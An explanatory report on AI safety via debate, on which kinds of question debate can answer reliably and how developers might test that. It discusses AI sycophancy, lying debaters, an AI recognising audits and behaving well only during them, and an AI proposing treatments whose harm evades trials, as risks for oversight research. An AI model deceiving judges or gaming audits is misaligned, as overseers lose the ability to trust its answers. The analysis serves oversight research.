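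People already act on practical advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites a comparison by Cheng and colleagues in which several AI models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, telling people more of what they wanted to hear. People also seem to show some caution, since participants in another study it cites seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

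People who ask AI for practical advice usually get it from one model with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy. In experiments with human consultants, the consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

The COVID-19 study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, shows how this could affect beliefs about health. Judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when a consultant argued against what they already believed. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. An opposing debater would probably have helped these judges. But the study tested whether judges could tell if claims were true, not whether they could decide if a particular person should have a vaccine or an operation.

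### Have researchers tested debate on personal decisions?

Researchers do not seem to have tested debate on decisions like these where the judge is the person who must live with the result. The closest studies either don't use debate or don't involve a personal decision.

In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters with experience giving advice compared replies to people who had asked for help with their well-being, without knowing who had written each reply. They more readily identified the AI's replies as AI-written, but still preferred them. The study also tested replies that an AI had revised, either alone or with an expert's guidance. But it didn't test debate, and it measured how good the advice looked, not what happened to people who followed it. Sycophantic advice could therefore score well even if following it turned out badly.

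Several medical systems use something called debate. In *BLUEmed* (2026), two AI experts argue about whether a clinical note contains an error. One relies on the medical website WebMD and the other on material from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. An AI judge then decides without seeing the note, so that it has to rely on the arguments and the evidence. In *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026), one model is prompted to simulate both an advocate and a sceptic for each unclear diagnosis and then to act as the judge. *Dialectic-Med* (2026) also has an AI make the decision, as a mediator between a proponent and an opponent.

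These systems may help doctors find mistakes, but they don't show whether a person can judge the debate. *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing that question by turning an AI debate about a rare disease into a workspace where clinicians can inspect the debate and step in while it is still going on. But the debate is still about which illness the patient has, and two patients with the same illness may reasonably want different treatments.

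Success would be hard to measure in any case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* mentions a debate study by Carro and colleagues (2025) that used subjective questions. Such questions have no right answers, so a study can't measure accuracy with them, but it can still detect bias. When the debaters took turns, judges could favour whoever spoke second. In the holiday debate, they could favour Bob for that reason, whichever destination he chose.

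### A cure for cancer

The 2020 commenter placed the question "what is a reasonable way of curing cancer?" between mathematics and philosophy, and thought debate was probably safe for it but wasn't certain.

People can act on the answer in stages, which makes the question safer to answer by debate. Suppose a debate concludes that a certain drug will cure a type of lung cancer. Researchers can test the drug on cells and animals, then on a few volunteers to find a safe dose, and then on larger groups. In the last stage, they usually assign patients at random to the new drug or the standard treatment. If the debate was wrong, the trial will probably show it before thousands of people take the drug.

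Debate then only selects the candidates for testing, but its reliability still matters. Suppose researchers test 100 drugs chosen by debate. A drug that works has a 90% chance of passing its trial, and one that doesn't work has a 2.5% chance.

| Drugs that really work | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Share of approved drugs that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 73% |
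| 10 in 100 | 9 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 50 in 100 | 45 | 1.3 | 3% |

If debate nominates mostly bad drugs, most of the approved ones could be bad too. A second independent trial would reduce the share of approved drugs that are bad from 73% to about 7%, but it would take more time and more patients.

Trials also miss some kinds of harm. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of seeing no such death. If a million patients then take the drug, about 100 of them would die from it. A five-year trial can't detect a cancer that the drug causes after ten years. Patients who were too old or too ill to take part may also react differently from those who did.

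These gaps are particularly worrying if an AI can identify them. It could then propose a treatment whose harm appears only after the trial ends. Training the AI on trial results wouldn't necessarily discourage this, because the treatment would have passed the trial.

A trial also can't recover a good idea that the debate rejected. If the judge prefers a plausible but useless drug to a real cure, the trial shows only that the chosen drug failed, and the cure may stay unknown. Some treatments are dangerous even to test. A virus engineered to kill tumours could spread beyond the volunteers, so researchers would need strong evidence of its safety before the first injection.

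### Forecasting what a policy will do

Kovařík and Carey list choosing between two immigration policies and choosing a restaurant as questions on which a compelling lie might defeat the right answer. The policy choice affects far more people, and judging it requires a forecast of, say, the next ten years, which nobody can check by quoting a text.

The method of halving that exposes a false count of prime numbers doesn't work for processes that involve chance. Irving and colleagues explain that in a simulation with randomness at each step, a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

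Suppose unemployment is 8%, and each month it is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.1 percentage points. Alice claims a new policy will bring it down to 2% in five years, and describes a future in which it falls every month. Bob challenges half of the period, then half of that, until they are arguing about a single month. The judge sees a fall of 0.1 points, which had a 50% chance of happening, and finds nothing wrong. But the chance of 60 falls in a row is about one in a billion billion.

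Bob can win this debate by asking the judge to count the rises and falls, since random changes ought to partly cancel out. Irving and colleagues don't think there is always a revealing pattern like this. Bob can't just object that Alice's future is improbable, because in this example every exact sequence of 60 rises and falls has the same tiny probability, including the sequences an honest debater would describe.

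Bob could instead describe another plausible future in which unemployment rises. This would show that one imagined future can't settle the question, but a dishonest debater could do the same to cast doubt on a reasonable forecast.

Another possibility is to write down all the random events in advance, so that the simulation has only one possible result. Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to debate this way, especially about chaotic processes, where a tiny early change can greatly alter what happens later.

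The debaters could also argue about an average. If Alice claims that unemployment falls by 0.5 points on average across a million simulated futures, Bob can challenge her average for one half of them, then for half of that half, and reach a single future in about 20 rounds. The judge would need to understand which futures each half contained. Even then, the debate would show what the simulation predicts, which helps only if the simulation is a good model of the country. Researchers can estimate how often people accept an argument by asking many people, but they can't run a country's next ten years many times to measure a real average.

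### Are the most important decisions forecasts?

A reader of UK AISI's safety case objected that most important questions for a safe AI would be forecasts. The reader's examples included whether to deploy its next version, adopt a new form of governance or release a new technology. Answering them could require simulating the whole world, including the AI itself, and there may be no shortcut for predicting the result. The reader couldn't see how a debate would approximate a proof that such a decision was good.

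This is a strong objection to expecting proof from debate, but a weaker one to using debate at all, because governments have to make policy without proof. A debate could reveal an arithmetic error, an omitted cost or a similar policy that failed elsewhere. Its verdict shouldn't make anyone certain, but it would be useful if it led to fewer mistakes than the advice a government would otherwise follow.

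UK AISI's proposal excludes value judgements, which rules out many of these questions, because judging whether a policy is good involves deciding whose interests matter. Its debate method would probably also give no answer to many long-range forecasting questions, since small errors can change the conclusions.

Even for AI research, UK AISI treats advice as a separate danger. Its plan includes a version of the system that suggests research directions to developers but can't run code. UK AISI says this version needs its own safety argument, covering attempts to persuade or blackmail researchers, misleading advice, and the risk that people lose skill by relying on it too much.

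In the discussion of the safety case, a defender of UK AISI's work suggested a more modest use for debate. Even if debaters can't explain a better theory to people, they might still show that a question lies outside the range where the familiar theory works. For example, if economists have studied only small increases in the minimum wage, a debater could point out that the evidence doesn't cover doubling it. That would stop the judge from putting too much trust in a forecast of what doubling it would do.

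A government could then try the policy in a few towns first. This works for a minimum wage, which the government can lower again. A small trial is much less reassuring for a new AI system that might behave well during the trial and differently once it had more power.

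## How can one tell which class a question falls into?

Irving and colleagues thought it might be enough to know which questions people can't judge with confidence, but someone still has to identify those questions. Several tests could help, though some need questions with known answers. The others can show that debate is failing on a class of questions, but not that it is working.

### Reversing the speaking order

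Developers can hold the same debate twice, with a different debater speaking last each time. If the question has a yes or no answer and the verdict changes, one verdict must be wrong.

In feature debate, where each argument reveals one fact, Kovařík and Carey show how large the error could be. Suppose the judge's final belief is 0.4 when one debater speaks last and 0.7 when the other does. If the true answer is 0.55, both beliefs are wrong by 0.15, and any other true answer is further from at least one of them. A gap of 0.3 therefore implies a possible error of at least 0.15, and the error could reach 0.6 if the true answer is 1.

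The absence of a gap does not show that the judge's answer is right. In the lawsuit that depended on whether the number of reversals was odd or even, a debate with too few turns left the judge at 1/2 whoever spoke last, an error of 1/2.

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows something similar. When the players revealed four pixels in total, the honest player won 68.4% of the time if the liar went first, but only 51.0% if the honest player did. When the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, these figures were 86.7% and 83.8%. The order then changed the honest player's win rate by only about three points, but the liar still won roughly 15% of the games.

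People may also favour whoever speaks first, because an opening statement can shape how they interpret the rest of the debate. If this roughly cancels the advantage of having the last word, developers will see no gap even though both effects distort the verdicts.

### Seeing whether the judge settles

Another test is to ask the judge for a probability after every turn. If the probability is still swinging near the end, one more turn might have changed the verdict. Developers can also double the number of turns and see whether the winner changes.

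A steady belief can still be wrong. In the restaurant example, the judge was 92% sure after one turn each and 88% sure after two, but all the evidence together pointed to 12%. Someone who extended the debate from one turn each to two would have concluded that the judge's belief had settled.

Judges may also decide too early. In *The limits of AI safety via debate*, Marius Hobbhahn imagines two debaters who both know that accepted physics is fundamentally wrong. The honest debater has to explain an unfamiliar theory, while the liar can argue from what the judge already believes. If the judge stops before understanding the new theory, the liar wins.

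Hobbhahn originally wrote that for debate to work, the judge had to be able to break the concepts into parts and understand them, had to want the truth, and had to resist simple but false explanations. He also worried that debaters had a reason to deceive. After discussing these points with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, he withdrew or weakened most of them. Shah persuaded him that the honest debater can start by pointing out flaws in the old theory and then introduce the new physics gradually.

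They agreed that the remaining question was whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least when the judge means well. Developers can test this directly.

### Making one debater lie

Developers run this test by assigning one debater a false answer and counting how often it wins. Irving and colleagues point out that if an honest debater can beat every liar, honesty is the best strategy, so a debater trained to play as well as possible would become honest.

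How often the liar wins depends on how it chooses its lie. Suppose each question has nine false answers, and each would fool the judge on a different 1% of questions. A liar who picks one at random wins 1% of the time, but a liar who can tell which one will work wins 9% of the time. Irving and colleagues used the more demanding measure in their digit experiment. They played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

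The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, but the mistakes the judge made when it saw random pixels did not. A judge's ordinary mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to what a liar can exploit.

In *Writeup*, OpenAI's researchers wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. If debates met that target, the team planned to try harder to make them fail, using more difficult questions, people hired to find weaknesses, and perhaps a bounty for anyone who succeeded. The researchers thought that even then they might not know whether the method would work with superhuman debaters.

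A lie that a model was told to defend may also be easier to catch than an honest mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports tests in which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 198 very difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond collection, with no opposing debater. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6.1% of the time. This rose to 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and should keep its defence convincing, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

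In a separate run, Sonnet gave the answer it thought was right and was wrong on 47 questions. Haiku accepted seven of these wrong answers, or 14.9%. The numbers are small, and the questions Sonnet got wrong were probably harder than average. Assigned lies can therefore be misleading, since many of them concern questions the model would never have answered wrongly on its own.

### Auditing the answers

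If people can find the right answers some other way, they can check a random sample of debate's answers. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after n checks without an error, people can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

The number of checks needed depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does:

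| Harm from a wrong answer, compared with the benefit of a right one | Error rate must be below | Checks needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 times | 12% | about 24 |
| 99 times | 1% | about 300 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| A million times | about one in a million | about 3 million |

Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks if none of them finds an error, and about 4,700 if one does. An audit is therefore practical for restaurant advice but not for decisions where one mistake would be catastrophic.

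The sample must also resemble the questions people will use debate to answer. Suppose 1% of those questions are high-impact. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 30 of them, so even if the audit found no errors, the error rate on high-impact questions could still be nearly 10%. An audit can therefore miss aimed errors, which fall where they do the most harm. Developers could check extra high-impact questions if they can recognise them, but this wouldn't help if the AI could recognise the audit and behave well only during it.

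Known answers aren't always reliable either. The OpenAI team held debates about short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube with a large air bubble melts in a glass. They wanted questions that confused careful judges but had one clear answer that the debaters understood. Several promising questions were underspecified, which the team noticed only when they prepared the dishonest arguments and found a reasonable case for a different answer. A puzzle about slinkies was also a problem, because videos showed what happened but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

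If 1% of an answer key is wrong, an audit can't reliably show that debate's error rate is 0.1%. Some of the apparent errors will be correct answers, and a debate that repeats a mistake in the key will be marked correct.

### Comparing judges and their confidence

A judge is well calibrated if, for example, they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. People could rely on such a judge's confident verdicts and ignore the rest.

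Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) describes a version of debate built on this idea. The judge should favour an answer only after hearing a fully satisfactory case for it. If one debater argued much better but left important questions open, the judge should stay at 50–50. Bowman accepted that many debates would end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts judges did give were right.

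He reported that in Michael and colleagues' reading experiment, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, even after the participants had practised for several hours a week over several months. Unless the judges were confident in every verdict, the error rate among their confident verdicts must have been higher.

Calibration is also an average. Suppose a judge is 90% sure on each of 100 questions and gets 90 right. The judge looks perfectly calibrated, but may have got all 80 chemistry questions right and only half of the 20 ethics questions. Researchers would have to measure calibration separately for each class, which they can't do where they don't know the answers.

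Agreement between judges is easier to measure. If two judges read the same debates on yes-or-no questions and disagree on 20% of them, one judge must be wrong each time they disagree. Their average error rate is therefore at least 10%, whatever the right answers are. As with the speaking order, this is only a minimum, because two judges who share a bias can agree on every question and be wrong about most of them.

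Bowman asks whether there are topics or kinds of argument on which people keep making mistakes even after repeated correction. He says this question seems to fall between scientific fields, so there isn't much evidence on how worried to be. Such a blind spot could undermine the whole method, and comparing judges wouldn't reveal it if everyone had it.

### Letting debaters admit ignorance

Debate can be safe without answering every question. If a question is too hard, a debater should be able to win by showing that the debate can't settle it, as long as the opponent has a chance to prove otherwise.

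Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns choosing a branch of a tree. Each path ends in a number, which Alice wants to be high and Bob wants to be low. The debate is about whether Bob can keep the result to 4 or less, but each side gets only one move, and some paths are longer than that.

In one version of the game, Bob can answer either of Alice's moves by ending the game at 4 or 2. If Alice claims that two moves aren't enough to settle the question, Bob proves her wrong by making the right reply, so the longer paths don't matter.

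In the other version, Alice can choose a branch where Bob must either end the game at 10 or continue it. Ending at 10 would lose him the argument, so he continues, and the debate runs out of moves. Alice has shown that two moves can't settle the question. A longer debate would have shown that best play gives 5, so Bob can't keep the result to 4.

The same idea works for a long game of Go. Alice claims that 100 moves aren't enough to find out who wins. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim.

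To test whether this works with people, developers could take a reading-comprehension question and remove the passage that contains the answer. The right verdict is then "nobody can tell from this text". If a debater can still win by confidently making up an answer, the judge isn't rewarding debaters for admitting they don't know.

Irving and colleagues point out that developers can measure whether debaters admit ignorance so often that debate becomes useless. However, they might not notice when debaters confidently answer questions they should have declined, because the opponent may be unable to win by objecting.

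How debate fails can therefore matter more than how often it succeeds. Suppose debate gives the right answer to 80% of questions in each of two classes. It ends the other 20% with "we can't tell" in the first class (honest ignorance) and with a wrong answer in the second (successful lies). If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −9 and "we can't tell" 0, the average question is worth 0.8 in the first class and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 in the second. Counting only the right answers would make the two classes look equally safe.

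The rules have to allow this difference to show, so the judge can't be limited to "yes" and "no".

### Examining the question beforehand

Before holding a debate, people can check whether the question has a structure that makes errors easier to find. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out conditions under which a person can safely accept a claim from a single AI. The claim must be definitely true or false, and the person must be able to carry out the checks on it. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says, and the person's error rate while checking must have a known limit.

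One of its examples is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that must be true, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks items at random. If there are 100 items and one is false, each check has at least a 1% chance of finding it. But if the organiser does each check correctly only 90% of the time, the schedule would have to pass more than 300 checks to limit the risk of accepting a bad one to 5%. A question can therefore have the right structure and still need more checking than anyone will do.

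An average success rate isn't enough to meet these conditions, because an AI might give accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely. The paper also excludes contested judgements, creative work and questions about personal preferences. The conditions identify only questions where a guarantee is possible, so they leave out some that are safe to ask. Choosing a holiday, for example, would fail them, even though debate about it is probably harmless.

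Elasky and colleagues suggest checking the AI models instead, before deployment, for the two conditions that the successful pairings met: the judge verifies the critic's claims, and the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does. Developers can check the first condition by reading the judge's reasoning, but measuring the second again requires knowing which answers are wrong.

### Carrying results from one class to another

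The main difficulty with classifying questions is that assigned lies, audits and calibration all depend on known answers, while people most want debate for questions whose answers they don't know. Li and colleagues note that AI training has relied heavily on rewards that a computer can check, such as numerical answers and tests of code, but that many important tasks are too subjective or fuzzy to check this way.

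Developers therefore have to test debate on some questions and hope that the results hold for others. Like Irving and Askell, Bowman wanted to start with subjects where researchers could check the answers, then move the judges to much harder and less familiar ones. He called it "a big open question" whether this would work.

Results can change even between sets of questions that look similar. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 66.9% of Sonnet's right answers and 14.9% of its wrong ones. On 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection, Haiku accepted 25.0% of Sonnet's right answers and 32.1% of its wrong ones. The difference between those last two rates may be due to chance, but Haiku's approval was no longer useful evidence that an answer was right. Testing the pair only on GPQA Diamond would not have revealed this.

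A different pair of models did better on the same harder questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73.5% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 36.9% of its wrong ones. The reliability of the verdicts therefore depends on the models as well as the class of question. It also depends on the rules. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level reached with the stronger one. A classification should name the judge, the debaters and the rules, and developers should repeat the tests when any of them changes.

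One way to narrow the gap is to use questions that experts can answer but judges can't. Bowman's group helped create GPQA for this purpose. Specialists wrote the questions, others in the same subfield confirmed they could answer them, and scientists from different fields did poorly even after half an hour or more with internet access. A physicist judging a debate about organic chemistry is somewhat like a person judging a more capable AI, except that a chemist can later say who was right.

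Researchers could also practise predicting debate's error rate in a new subject, which they will eventually need to do where nobody knows the answers. For example, they could use results from physics and law to predict the error rate in medicine, then check the prediction against known medical answers. If such predictions regularly fail, there is little reason to trust one about ethics. If they succeed, that is some evidence for trusting it, although every subject tested will be one where somebody knew the answers.

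### When the classification is wrong

A question that looks safe can depend on one that isn't. The answer to "How many people will be poor under this budget?" depends on tax rates and household incomes, which debaters could settle, but also on what counts as poor. If that is in dispute, the budget question is no safer than the question of where to set the poverty line.

People may not discover which class a question falls into until the debate has begun. In OpenAI's physics debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" seemed clear until a debater used it to mean the ice alone in one part of an argument and the ice together with its air bubble in another. Anyone who had classified the question as ordinary physics would have had to reconsider. A sensible rule is to classify a question by the least reliable judgement its answer requires, and to reclassify it if the debate reveals a less reliable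 one.

Deciding which class a question belongs to is also a judgement, and it can go wrong in all the same ways. People who want an answer have a reason to call the question safe. They could ask two AIs to debate the classification, but someone would still have to judge that debate and may get it wrong. Kovařík and Carey consider holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, and warn that it could be even harder to judge than the original question.

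Even a few classification mistakes can outweigh debate's other errors. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 questions are unsafe, and people wrongly label five of those as safe. They correctly label the other 900, and debate answers all 900 correctly. If debate gets half of the five wrong, its error rate on the questions labelled safe is about 0.28%. If a wrong answer has 999 times the impact of a right one, the tolerable error rate is only 0.1%, so debate exceeds it nearly threefold. An audit can detect this problem only if it samples from all the questions people labelled safe, including borderline ones, rather than from clear examples chosen because their answers are known.
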